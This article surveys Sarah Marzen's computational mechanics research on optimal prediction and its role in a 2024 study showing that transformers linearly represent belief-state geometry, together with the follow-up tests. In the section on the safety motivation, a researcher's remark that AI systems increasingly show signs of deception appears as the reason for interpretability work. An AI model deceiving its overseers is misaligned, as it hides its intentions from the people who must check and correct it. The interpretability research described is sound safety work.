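# Sarah Marzen and the use of computational mechanics in AI interpretability

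## Marzen's research on prediction before 2024

Sarah Marzen is a physicist at the Claremont Colleges in California who studies how well living things and artificial networks can predict what comes next. In 2024 she and four co-authors published *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a paper in AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model and how that produces the model's behaviour. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs probabilities for the next one. At each position in the sequence it holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial data and found that the residual stream contained the beliefs about the data's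 hidden source that a perfect predictor would need.

They knew what to look for because of computational mechanics, a theory from physics that describes the structure of a process and what it takes to predict it optimally. Marzen had by then worked with the theory for a decade, mostly on the practical question of how close a given predictor comes to the best possible one.

### The theory of optimal prediction

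A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a machine that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each step. Each token x has a matrix T^(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

Someone who watches the tokens never sees the states. The best such an observer can do is to keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far, and to revise it whenever a token arrives. Write the belief as a row vector η. On seeing x, the new belief is

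η' = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. The top of the fraction weighs up every way in which the machine could have emitted x and ended in each state. The bottom is the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to one. This is Bayes' rule for a moving target.

Shai and colleagues illustrate it with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts over. It has three hidden states, one for each place in the cycle, which can be named for what they emit next: the 0 state, the 1 state and the random state.

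An observer who has seen no output assigns probability 1/3 to each state. Suppose the machine then emits a 0. It may have been in the 0 state, which always emits a 0 and leads to the 1 state, and this possibility has weight 1/3. Or it may have been in the random state, which emits a 0 half the time and leads back to the 0 state, and this has weight 1/6. It can't have been in the 1 state, which never emits a 0. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1/2, gives probability 2/3 that the machine is now in the 1 state and 1/3 that it is in the 0 state. If a 1 comes next, only the 1 state can have emitted it, so after "01" the observer is certain that the next bit will be random. After "10", the same calculation gives the 0 state and the 1 state probability 1/2 each.

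| Tokens seen | Belief (0 state, 1 state, random state) | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three beliefs assign equal probability to the two possible next tokens. An observer who cared only about the next token might treat them as the same belief, but would then predict the token after that less accurately.

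Continuing the updates produces seven belief states in total. Three tokens are always enough to make the observer certain of the state, and from then on the belief goes round the cycle. The mixed-state presentation of the process is the set of all belief states an optimal observer can reach, with the transitions between them. Each belief here consists of three numbers that add up to one, so it is also a point in a triangle, the probability simplex for three states. The arrangement of the points in this triangle is the belief state geometry. Some other three-state machines have infinitely many belief states, and for the Mess3 process, which the 2024 experiment used, they form a fractal.

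One can also describe prediction without a hidden machine, by grouping past sequences that imply the same probabilities for the whole future. Each group is a causal state. The causal states and the transitions between them form the epsilon-machine, the smallest optimal predictor of the process. In an epsilon-machine, the current state and the next token together determine the next state, which is not true of HMMs in general.

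For Zero-One-Random the epsilon-machine has three states, so predicting takes no more states than generating, which is unusual. Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield (2024), in *Complexity-calibrated benchmarks for machine learning reveal when prediction algorithms succeed and mislead*, give an example of a generator with two hidden states. When it emits a 0 from one of them, it may stay in that state or move to the other. Each further 0 slightly changes the observer's belief about which state the generator is in, so an optimal predictor has to count the 0s since the last 1, and the epsilon-machine has infinitely many states.

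Once the predictor has the causal state σ, the best policy is simple: guess the likeliest token. That gives a formula for the lowest error rate anyone can reach,

P_min = Σ p(σ) [1 − max p(x|σ)]

where the sum runs over the causal states and the maximum over the tokens. In Zero-One-Random a perfect predictor goes wrong only on the random bit, and there only half the time, so P_min is 1/6 and the best possible accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. A predictor that remembers only the last token gets 2/3 right. Remembering two tokens gains nothing, and remembering three reaches the maximum.

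In a 2020 interview for Scripps College's *Spotlight on Faculty*, Marzen described experiments on human prediction in these terms. Luck may give an accuracy of up to 50%, and the maximum may be anything up to 100%, depending on what the experimenters show people. Interpreting a person's score requires both figures, so Marzen and collaborators used sequences for which they knew what the best possible predictor would predict. A score of 80% would be nearly perfect on Zero-One-Random but poor on a sequence with no randomness.

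### From Berkeley to Claremont

According to a 2023 CV, Marzen earned a physics degree at Caltech and then, in 2016, a PhD at Berkeley under Michael DeWeese. The dissertation was on rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits lossy compression needs for a given amount of error. Marzen learned computational mechanics from James Crutchfield of the University of California, Davis, one of the theory's founders. Marzen was a teaching assistant for Crutchfield's graduate course in the fall of 2015, a year after the two began publishing together. The CV lists about fifteen joint papers.

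Marzen then held a postdoctoral fellowship in the physics of living systems at MIT, and in August 2019 became an assistant professor in the science department shared by Pitzer, Scripps and Claremont McKenna colleges. In 2022 and 2023 Marzen gave eight invited talks titled "How well do neurons, humans, and artificial neural networks predict?", in which the neurons were biological neurons grown in culture.

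In rate-distortion theory, a predictor with limited memory has to compress the past, and should discard whatever matters least for the future. Compressing the raw past is impractical for long memories, because the number of possible pasts doubles with every binary token. Computational mechanics shows that it is enough to compress the causal states, and there may be only a handful of those. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014), written while Marzen was at Berkeley, applied this to a chaotic system with four causal states. As the number of bits allowed grew, the best compressed description added the four states one at a time, in order of usefulness. This order differed from a ranking of the states by how predictable the next token is in each.

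### When the past has no end of things to tell

The mutual information between a process's past and its future is a natural measure of how much the past tells about the future. It is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future. For some processes, it grows without limit as one looks at longer stretches. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby argued in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001) that the growing part is the unique measure of how complex the underlying dynamics are.

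Crutchfield and Marzen (2015) showed in *Signatures of Infinity* that a simple process can produce such growth. In their example, a coin's bias is chosen at random, and the same coin is then flipped forever. An observer who doesn't know the bias can learn it from past flips and so better predict future ones, but past flips are no help to an observer who already knows it. Such a process is non-ergodic, meaning that a single run, however long, never shows the full range of behaviour, because the coin's bias stays fixed.

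The size of the effect follows from how fast one learns. With K unknown parameters, M past tokens narrow the estimate of each to a variance of order 1/M, which cuts the uncertainty by (K/2) log M. The next N tokens would cut it by (K/2) log N on their own, and past and future together cut it by (K/2) log(M+N). What past and future share is the overlap:

(K/2) log M + (K/2) log N − (K/2) log(M+N) = (K/2) log(MN/(M+N))

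This has no upper limit, even though each coin on its own has no memory. Bialek and colleagues had already found that the growth is logarithmic. Crutchfield and Marzen's derivation shows why, and they concluded that one has to know the mechanism behind the growth as well as its rate. An appendix gives an example of the opposite problem. A single spin in the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet, at its critical temperature, is part of a system that physicists regard as truly complex, yet the spin's past shares at most 1 + log₂5 bits (about 3.3) with its future.

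The paper also ranks ergodic processes by the resources needed to predict them. At the lowest level, a fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Higher up, no fixed number of tokens is enough, but a finite epsilon-machine is. Above that are processes that a finite HMM can generate but that no observer with finite resources can predict optimally. At the highest level, past and future share infinite information. Shai and colleagues later cited the paper in connection with extending their own framework to non-ergodic data, which they think is necessary for natural language.

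Most processes have uncountably many causal states, too many for a predictor to store. In *Nearly maximally predictive features and their dimensions* (2017), Marzen and Crutchfield studied approximations that group nearby belief states together. The belief states form a cloud of points in the simplex, which is divided into a grid of cells of width ε, and all the beliefs in one cell are treated as the same. A finer grid gives better predictions but needs more cells. The number of occupied cells grows roughly as (1/ε)^D, where D is the fractal dimension of the cloud. The paper used such dimensions to bound how fast the number of features, and the memory needed to encode them, rise with predictive power.

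A predictor can approximate an infinite set of belief states with few resources if the set's dimension is low. The common alternative is a Markov model, which uses only the last few tokens. It wastes memory by distinguishing between pasts that predict the same future, and Marzen and Crutchfield found that features built from belief states can do substantially better. Their result was about an ideal predictor rather than a neural network, but it treated the geometry of belief states as what a predictor with limited resources has to approximate. Shai and colleagues cite their paper for the Mess3 process.

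### How far networks fall short

The first networks Marzen studied were recurrent networks, which keep an internal state and update it with each input. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network that takes little computation to train, because its internal connections stay fixed, often at random values, and training adjusts only the output layer. Designers of reservoirs had mostly tried to maximise memory, assuming that a network with good memory of its input would also predict it well.

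Marzen (2017), in *The difference between memory and prediction in linear recurrent networks*, showed that the assumption can fail completely. She considered a network with state x and input s that updates by the rule x(n+1) = Wx(n) + s(n)v. For each past or future time, she took the best linear estimate of the input from the current state and computed the squared correlation between that estimate and the actual input. The memory capacity is the sum of these squared correlations over all past times, and the predictive capacity is the sum over all future times.

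For a single node, and an input whose correlations die away as e^(−α|t|), the predictive capacity is

PC = e^(2α)(1 − W²) / [(e^(2α) − 1)(e^(2α) − W²)]

Memory capacity peaks as W approaches 1, where the node holds a long-run average of everything it has received. Predictive capacity drops to zero at that point and peaks at W = 0, where the node holds only the latest input. With α = 0.1, that peak is about 4.5. These results come from an extreme kind of input. When Marzen mixed a slow and a fast correlation, prediction was best at W of about 0.8, a compromise between keeping and forgetting past inputs.

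Like nearly all of Marzen's work, the paper includes an upper bound on performance. The bound comes from the Wiener filter, the best linear forecast from the entire past, which no linear network can beat. For the mixed input the bound was 1.652, and one well-chosen node reached about 1.65. Random linear networks needed around five nodes to match it reliably, and random nonlinear networks, tested on a different input, did not do so with ten. Marzen left open whether optimising nonlinear networks, the kind that matter in practice, would also reduce the number of nodes needed.

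Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, used epsilon-machines to obtain the optimum. They took a library of all the epsilon-machine layouts with up to four states and two tokens, gave them random probabilities, and analysed 798 of the resulting machines. Each machine generated 5,000 tokens, half for training and half for testing. They compared three kinds of predictor: a linear model that uses the last few tokens, a reservoir computer, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose internal connections are also trained.

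The output of these machines ought to be easy to predict. One of them generates the Even Process, in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. Predicting it requires only the parity of the current run of 1s, which a single unit can track with the rule h(t+1) = x(t)(1 − h(t)). An LSTM with one node can in principle do the same, but trained networks of many sizes still fell short of optimal prediction.

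Marzen and Crutchfield measured each predictor's accuracy, how many bits it would take to send its predictions to someone else, and how far the predictor was from the best available trade-off between accuracy and number of bits.

| Predictor | Average shortfall in accuracy | Average distance from the best trade-off | Worst shortfall in accuracy at the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 4.2% | 4.5% | 25.5% |
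| Reservoir computer | 1.8% | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| LSTM | 21.5% | 0.8% | 50% |

The LSTM, the most powerful of the three, was the least accurate but the most efficient for its accuracy. Marzen and Crutchfield attributed the inaccuracy to overfitting and had no explanation for the efficiency. The figures need some care because the paper also gives an overall average shortfall of about 5%, which is hard to reconcile with 21.5% for LSTMs, and because 2,500 training tokens is very little for such a network.

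In earlier work, Bayesian structural inference, which infers the epsilon-machine from the data and uses it to predict, had reached the optimum with far fewer tokens. Marzen and Crutchfield took this as a reason to infer causal states explicitly. Their point is fair for small machines, but the comparison favours a method that searches among machines of the same kind that generated the data.

In the last of these papers, *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023), Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield used much larger epsilon-machines, built at random from 30, 300 or 3,000 candidate states. They drew a random destination for every state and token, then drew the token probabilities, and kept only the states the machine keeps returning to, usually about 80% of the candidates. For large machines built this way, P_min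 settles near 1/4.

Their main target was the "next-generation" reservoir computer, a 2021 design that stores only the last few inputs and compensates with a more elaborate output layer. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on its error rate, based on the uncertainty that remains once those inputs are known. A better output layer can't lower this bound, because the information it would need has been discarded. On typical large machines, the bound was about 60% above P_min, even with a reasonable amount of memory. With P_min at 1/4, that is an error rate of at least 40%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. On a process with very long memory, where a perfect predictor errs once in 10,000 tokens, a five-token window raised the bound to one error in 50.

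Then they trained actual networks on 100 machines of 300 candidate states, keeping the size of the output layer equal. LSTMs outperformed every kind of reservoir, the reverse of the 2022 accuracy ranking, but they also made at least about 50% more errors than necessary. On the scale from the Scripps interview, chance is 50%, the maximum is about 75%, and the best networks reached roughly 62%. The version published in *Scientific Reports* in April 2024 adds that Marzen and colleagues tried several other ways of wiring the ordinary reservoirs, with virtually no effect.

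The paper opens by saying that systems such as GPT-4 have given people the impression that predicting sequences is nearly a solved problem, and that this "could not be further from the truth". The experiments support a narrower claim. They tested 110-node LSTMs but no transformers, on random machines that have none of the regularities of language. Their strength is the benchmark, since P_min, the minimum error rate, is calculated from the epsilon-machine and doesn't depend on how well any existing network performs. However, the benchmark applies only to a network's output. A network with an error rate 50% above the minimum may have failed to form the right beliefs, or may have formed them and used them badly. Finding out which requires examining its internal state.

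## The 2024 experiment on transformers

### How the group formed

The push to look inside a network came from the neuroscientist Adam Shai, who in late 2022 was a postdoctoral researcher training rats on simple tasks to study how expectations shape vision. ChatGPT came out during those experiments, and its behaviour shocked Shai, who had assumed that intelligence must depend on recurrent connections and other intricate features of brains. Transformers have no recurrent connections. Shai had come across computational mechanics about eight years earlier and had kept bringing it up, to the annoyance of lab colleagues, but had not found a use for it.

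Shai and Paul Riechers told Daniel Filan in episode 36 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024) that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had connected everyone. By their account, he met Shai at an event, and the two kept discussing whether the theory could apply to neural networks. He later wrote out of the blue to Riechers, who had done a PhD in Crutchfield's group, to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers told him that he sounded like a crazy person.

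Riechers and Shai at first had the same doubt, because computational mechanics describes how something changes over time, and information passes through a transformer's layers only once. Riechers changed his mind when he realised that the network's activations at each position depend on all the tokens up to that point, so they change along the text, much as an observer's belief does.

On a frustrating day with the rats, Shai messaged Marzen, and the two had a meeting. Eventually Shai, Marzen, Riechers and Gietelink Oldenziel looked together for ways to apply the theory to networks. Riechers said his first conversations with Shai took place almost a year before the interview. Marzen and Riechers were already collaborators by then, since the preprint of the benchmark study by Marzen and colleagues dates from March 2023.

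A Lightspeed Grant paid for the first part of the work. Shai continued it as an affiliate of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), a research organisation, and Riechers was a scholar for part of the time at MATS, a programme that connects new AI safety researchers with mentors. Lucas Teixeira was the fifth author. Shai published the first results in April 2024 in a post on the forum LessWrong, where he also announced that he and Riechers had funding to start Simplex, an AI safety research organisation. The full paper followed as a preprint in May, and Shai and colleagues presented it as a poster at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on 11 December.

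In the April post, Shai and colleagues name Marzen as a collaborator, thank her for suggestions on the text, and credit her and Crutchfield with the process that the experiment used. Neither the post nor the paper by Shai, Marzen and colleagues specifies who did which part of the work. The order of names doesn't show this either, since Marzen is second in the preprint and the MATS listing but fourth in the NeurIPS programme.

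When Filan asked what computational mechanics could contribute to the study of predictors with limited resources, Riechers pointed to Marzen's work on rate-distortion theory and added that the area was underdeveloped. The question matters because a realistic source, such as a board game or a natural language, has far more hidden states than a transformer's residual stream has dimensions, so the transformer must compress any beliefs it represents about that source. Shai and colleagues cite Marzen and Crutchfield's 2017 paper and propose adapting rate-distortion theory to the simplex of beliefs. They expect this to predict how a network's geometry develops during training.

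The group also draws on Crutchfield and Marzen's 2015 paper on non-ergodic processes, because a language model must infer what sort of text or user it is dealing with. The 2024 experiments did not test compressed beliefs or non-ergodic data, but their main source of data came directly from Marzen.

### The Mess3 process

Marzen and Crutchfield defined the Mess3 process in the supplement to their 2017 paper, as an example of a simple machine with a complicated set of belief states. It has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state favours one token, so one can call them the A, B and C states.

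At each step the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9, or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's favoured token with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. Marzen and Crutchfield had left both settings adjustable, with x as the probability of each move and α as the probability of the favoured token. They plotted the belief states for α = 0.6 and two values of x, and estimated fractal dimensions of about 1.8 and 1.9, close to the 2 of a filled triangle. The 2024 experiment kept x at 0.05 but raised α to 0.85, which made each token stronger evidence of the state.

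Multiplying the probabilities of moving and emitting gives the matrix for each token. For A, the rows of T^(A) are (0.765, 0.00375, 0.00375), (0.0425, 0.0675, 0.00375) and (0.0425, 0.00375, 0.0675). An observer who starts with a probability of one third for each state and sees an A can add up each column and normalise the sums to get the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Suppose that a second A follows. The machine may have moved in the meantime, which lowers the probability of the A state from 0.85 to 0.7725 and raises the other two to 0.11375 each. Multiplying each by the chance that the state emits an A gives 0.6566, 0.0085 and 0.0085. These add up to 0.6737, and dividing by that gives a belief of about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). The same calculation yields the other rows here:

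| Tokens seen | Belief (A state, B state, C state) | Chance that the next token is A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.674, 0.163, 0.163 |
| AA | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 0.756, 0.122, 0.122 |
| AB | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.348, 0.504, 0.148 |
| BA | 0.593, 0.355, 0.052 | 0.504, 0.348, 0.148 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens in a different order, but the observer ends up favouring different states. A predictor that only counted tokens would therefore get the beliefs wrong.

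The update for each token squeezes the whole triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller triangle that reaches towards one corner. After an A, the belief must lie in the A triangle. The token before the A narrows it to one of three smaller triangles inside that one, and the token before that narrows it to a smaller one still. Riechers explained the fractal to Filan in this way, as the result of applying the same few rules over and over. For an observer with unlimited memory, the triangles would keep getting smaller forever, but the transformer in the experiment saw at most ten tokens. That still allows 88,572 different inputs, counting the shorter ones.

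### Finding the fractal

The transformer had four layers, each with one attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens. (The paper lists one head per layer, but the April post lists four.) Its residual stream was 64 numbers wide. The group trained it for a million rounds to predict the next token, using batches of 64 newly generated sequences. The training data came to hundreds of millions of tokens, so bad predictions were unlikely to come from a lack of data, which had been a likely cause in Marzen and Crutchfield's 2022 comparison. The network received no information about the hidden states.

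The group, however, had built the source, and could calculate the correct belief for every input with Bayes' rule. Each input i thus came with two lists of numbers: the activation aᵢ, which is the 64 numbers in the network's final layer, and the belief bᵢ, which is three probabilities. Linear regression then found the matrix W and the offset c that minimise

Σ ‖bᵢ − (W aᵢ + c)‖²

where the sum runs over the inputs. Such a map can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a cloud of points, but it can't bend it or move one point independently of the others. It has 195 adjustable numbers, too few to place tens of thousands of points one by one. Since the beliefs lie in a triangle, the question is whether there is a flat, two-dimensional view of the activations in which they fall where the beliefs fall.

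Seen from the right angle, the activations formed the predicted fractal, including much of its fine detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 or less in each probability. It fell to 0.0003 when the group used activations taken after the rescaling step that precedes the output. A team led by Piotrowski found in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2024) that transformers also form intermediate fractals inside the network, which differ from the optimal one but are closely related to it.

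With 64 dimensions to look through, one should worry about finding a shape because one went looking for it. The group ran several checks.

The researchers repeated the fit on snapshots of the network from different stages of training. Early snapshots showed only a rough outline of the fractal, and the detail emerged gradually, so neither the architecture nor the random starting values had produced it. The error of the fit also fell along with the network's prediction error, as one would expect if the network uses the beliefs to predict, but a correlation can't establish that it does.

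They also fitted the map on a random 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, repeating this 1,000 times. The fractal remained, with a similar error. Lastly, they shuffled the true beliefs among the inputs, so that the target points formed the same fractal but were paired with the wrong activations. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, because the best guess is the average when the data don't help predict the target. Of all the checks, this is the clearest evidence that the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary data.

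### The objection from the forum

The image got a lot of attention on LessWrong. One commenter advised readers to curb their excitement, arguing that the fractal came mostly from how Shai had chosen to visualise the data. The suspicion was reasonable, because some ways of plotting a random sequence produce fractals whatever the sequence means.

Shai answered that the group had picked Mess3 because the theory predicts a fractal for it. An intricate shape is a harder test than a simple one. To make the plot, the group applied only a linear projection and a constant offset to the activations, and Shai later added that the offset was unnecessary. The commenter, who had said that a direct projection of this kind would settle the matter, withdrew the objection.

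Any system that tracks the hidden state of Mess3 by Bayes' rule will produce the same fractal, because the fractal is a property of the correct beliefs. Finding it in a transformer means that the network represents the probability of each hidden state linearly. The beauty of the picture is not further evidence of this, though its fine detail shows how accurate the representation is.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem. In Mess3, the belief and the prediction of the next token are almost the same thing. The chance that the next token is an A equals

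0.11375 + 0.65875 × (probability of the A state)

and likewise for B and C. The third column of the table above is thus a shrunken copy of the second, and plotting next-token probabilities would give the same fractal at a smaller size. Any network that predicts Mess3 well has to have this information in its final layer. The linear arrangement is still a finding, since a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of probabilities, and good predictions alone don't guarantee that the probabilities themselves lie in a plane. But Mess3 can't reveal whether a transformer keeps track of anything beyond the next token.

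That was one of the main claims of the April post. Shai and colleagues explained it with the Zero-One-Random process, in which different beliefs can lead to the same next-token prediction, but their experiment used a process in which each belief leads to a different prediction. The evidence for the claim came in the May paper.

### A process that separates beliefs from predictions

The Random-Random-XOR process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. No token correlates with any other single token, and the structure appears only when tokens are considered three at a time. A perfect predictor always gets the third bit right and gets the random bits right half the time, for an error rate of 1/3.

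Suppose an observer knows where the blocks begin and has just seen the first bit of one. The next bit is random, so the prediction is 50:50 whether the first bit was 0 or 1. But the next two bits will be equal after a 0 and opposite after a 1. As with Zero-One-Random, merging the two beliefs would make the prediction worse one token later, and here it would raise the overall error rate to 1/2.

The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states. An observer is certain of the hidden state in five of the belief states and still uncertain in the other 31. Many of the 36 give the same next-token prediction. If a transformer kept only the information it needed to predict the next token, its representations of the 36 belief states would form a few clusters.

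The group trained a transformer on this process and repeated the regression. The fit failed in every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded when they concatenated the activations from all the layers. The 36 belief states appeared in that combined space as separate clusters in the predicted arrangement.

It makes sense that the final layer would lack the full belief. That layer is used only to predict the next token, so the network can discard other distinctions there without making the prediction worse. Later positions in the sequence draw only on the layers below an earlier position's final layer, so those layers have to hold the information about the more distant future. This doesn't explain why no single earlier layer was enough, and the group concluded only that the geometry can be spread over several layers.

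To compare beliefs with predictions directly, the researchers calculated three distances for each pair of belief states: between the beliefs themselves, between the network's representations of them, and between the corresponding next-token predictions. Distances in the network matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For Mess3, both matches were necessarily good.

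The comparison between the two figures is a little unfair, because the network's versions of the beliefs came from a regression fitted to reproduce them. It matters more that the regression succeeded at all. Next-token predictions alone couldn't have separated beliefs that share a prediction, so the network must contain information beyond those predictions.

The fit also had more freedom for Random-Random-XOR than for Mess3. Joining four layers gives at least 256 numbers per input, and the process can produce only 1,046 different inputs of up to ten tokens. With those proportions, a regression on random numbers would explain about a quarter of the variation in the beliefs by chance. The reported match is much better than that, but the group described its test on held-out inputs only for Mess3, where overfitting was less of a risk.

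Shai came to see Random-Random-XOR as the more informative of the two experiments. Reviewing the April post about 600 days later, Shai was still proud of it but said the most concrete change would be to include this process.

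## The argument about what networks should represent, and its tests since 2024

Most interpretability research searches a trained network's activations for features, the units of information that they encode. Features have no agreed definition, as Shai and colleagues point out, so a researcher who finds a pattern has little to check it against. Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that in many ways the field still doesn't know exactly what it is looking for.

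The group proposes starting from the training data. Anyone who knows the process that generated the data can calculate what an optimal predictor must track, then look for it in the network. How beliefs relate to features is still an open question, since one belief may combine several features and one feature may appear in several beliefs.

Shai and Riechers present this as work on AI safety, as in Shai's talk *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* (2024). Riechers told Mahalingam that AI systems increasingly show signs of deception, and that people mostly can't see a system's intentions unless they understand the geometry of its activations. His ambitions seem to have grown. In 2024 he told Filan that computational mechanics was a great foundation but not the answer to all of interpretability. A year later he described Simplex to Mahalingam as "a program to solve interpretability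 all the way". In the 2024 paper, which Marzen co-authored, the group argued only that AI models are hard to interpret, trust and improve without an understanding of their internal computations.

### From prediction to geometry

One step of the argument is a theorem that Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield published in 2001. As Shai and colleagues translate it, the theorem implies that a recurrent network can predict the next token as well as possible only if its state holds everything about the past that helps predict the entire future.

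A recurrent network's next state depends only on its current state and the next token. If two different pasts put the network in the same state, it will make the same predictions after both for as long as the same tokens follow. If all of those predictions are optimal, the two pasts must imply the same next-token probabilities after every possible continuation. They must then also imply the same probability for any longer sequence, because that probability is the product of next-token probabilities. An optimal network therefore needs different states for pasts that imply different probabilities for future sequences.

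Training on the next token thus penalises forgetting, though the penalty comes later. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation*, give an example of how much memory it can take to keep a count up to date. Storing the number of 1s among the last 1,000 bits takes about 10 bits, but updating it requires subtracting each bit as it leaves the window, which takes memory on the order of 1,000 bits.

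For transformers, the corresponding step is a hypothesis. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so information missing at one position may still be available at another. Shai and colleagues proposed that an optimal transformer nevertheless holds everything it needs to predict the entire future at each position, spread across the layers. Their 2024 paper showed that two small transformers represented the entire future, but some later descriptions of the result are stronger. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) cites it as having shown that transformers which minimise their loss must represent the entire future.

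The geometry also needs an explanation, because infinitely many HMMs can generate the same tokens, so the training data can't identify the one the researchers used. Shai and colleagues reply that every process has a standard description in terms of the probabilities of its future sequences, which corresponds to a minimal generator. They expect the beliefs to be about that generator's states.

Simplex has since extended this prediction to some processes that an HMM could generate only with infinitely many states. A more general kind of machine, related to quantum systems, can generate them with a few states. In a 2025 report, Simplex said that networks trained on such processes represented beliefs about the smaller machine's state. These beliefs can form various convex shapes. The simplex in the 2024 paper is a special case that arises because the hidden states of an HMM exclude one another.

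The linear form of the geometry is an empirical finding. For a hackathon held by Simplex, PIBBSS and the research organisation Apart in June 2024, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand. The transformer solved Random-Random-XOR perfectly, but without a linear belief geometry. Shai and colleagues take this to mean that their result was not trivial, since training produces a linear arrangement that good prediction doesn't require. They are right, but Goldstein's example also makes their hypothesis harder to refute, because a network may still have the beliefs in some other form when a linear fit fails.

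### How much depends on the architecture

Marzen co-authored none of the follow-up studies, although several use the Mess3 process. The earliest came from the same hackathon, where Keenan Pepper found that recurrent networks represent the belief geometry of the processes in the 2024 experiments. The theorem implies that an optimal recurrent network has this information, so Pepper's contribution was evidence of how such networks arrange it.

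Researchers in Leipzig compared the two kinds of network in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026). Their data came from a walker on a square grid that takes 20 random steps but has to finish at a given point. The walker's position and the time determine the probabilities for the rest of the walk. In one version, obstacles restrict the walker to moving up or down at three positions. The next step has the same probabilities at all three, but the probabilities of later steps differ, much as in Random-Random-XOR.

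Transformers with one or two layers kept the three positions separate. Immediately after the first attention step, three numbers accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations: the walker's average horizontal and vertical movement per step, and the logarithm of the time. The rest of the network turned these into a prediction. The Leipzig group also trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. The same three numbers could be read from their activations, but were mixed with other information. Predicting well seems to require a recurrent network to encode particular information, but not to arrange it in a particular way.

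The transformer result supports the group's argument less than it seems to. In a one-layer transformer, attention reads only the original tokens and their positions, so later positions can't use anything the network has worked out at earlier ones. Keeping the walker's three locations distinct therefore can't have improved any later prediction. The Leipzig researchers propose that attention obtains the walker's location with little extra computation, by averaging the moves so far, and the network doesn't discard it.

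### Whether networks use the beliefs

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether transformers use the beliefs, for example in something like a circuit for Bayesian updating.

Piotrowski and colleagues looked for one in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Bayesian updating goes step by step, but attention handles all the earlier tokens at once, by adding up a separate contribution from each. The researchers worked out what belief updating would look like under this restriction. For Mess3, the result is

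r = π + Σ (1 − 3x)ⁿ c(zₙ)

where π is the initial belief, zₙ is the token n places back, and c(z) is the change in belief that the token z would justify on its own. A token's influence fades because the machine may have moved since, and x is the probability of each move. With x = 0.15, the influence shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, so a token three places back has about a sixth of its original weight.

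The trained networks followed this closely. Their attention weights fell off at the predicted rate, almost regardless of which tokens were involved, and the activations after attention formed the fractal that the formula implies. Piotrowski and colleagues found the fractal using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the activations vary most, without using any information about the beliefs.

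The formula also predicts that transformers with one attention head will fail when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so the contributions have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did predict worse in these cases and formed an incomplete geometry, while those with two heads reached the predicted solution. Correctly predicting which networks would fail is better evidence than a regression would be that belief updating describes what the network does.

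It is only part of the mechanism. A second A in a row should change the belief less than the first did, and a sum of separate contributions can't produce this smaller change. The feedforward part of the layer turns the sum into something close to the full belief, but it is unclear how. The formula was also accurate mainly when each state emitted its favoured token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, while in the 2024 experiment that probability was 0.85.

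Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, found a problem with the regression method. X trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens, in three versions that differed in how clearly the tokens revealed the state. X then tried to recover the correct beliefs from the trained networks, from untrained networks, and from a plain record of the last four tokens. The first three rows of the table give the error of the recovered beliefs, so lower is better.

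| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.0029 |
| Untrained network | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Extra effect of swapping in a different state | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

The untrained networks did about as well as the trained ones. Beliefs in these processes depend mostly on recent tokens. Even a network with random weights passes on information about those tokens, and the regression can compute the beliefs from it. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. This objection applies less to the Mess3 result, because its fit improved during training.

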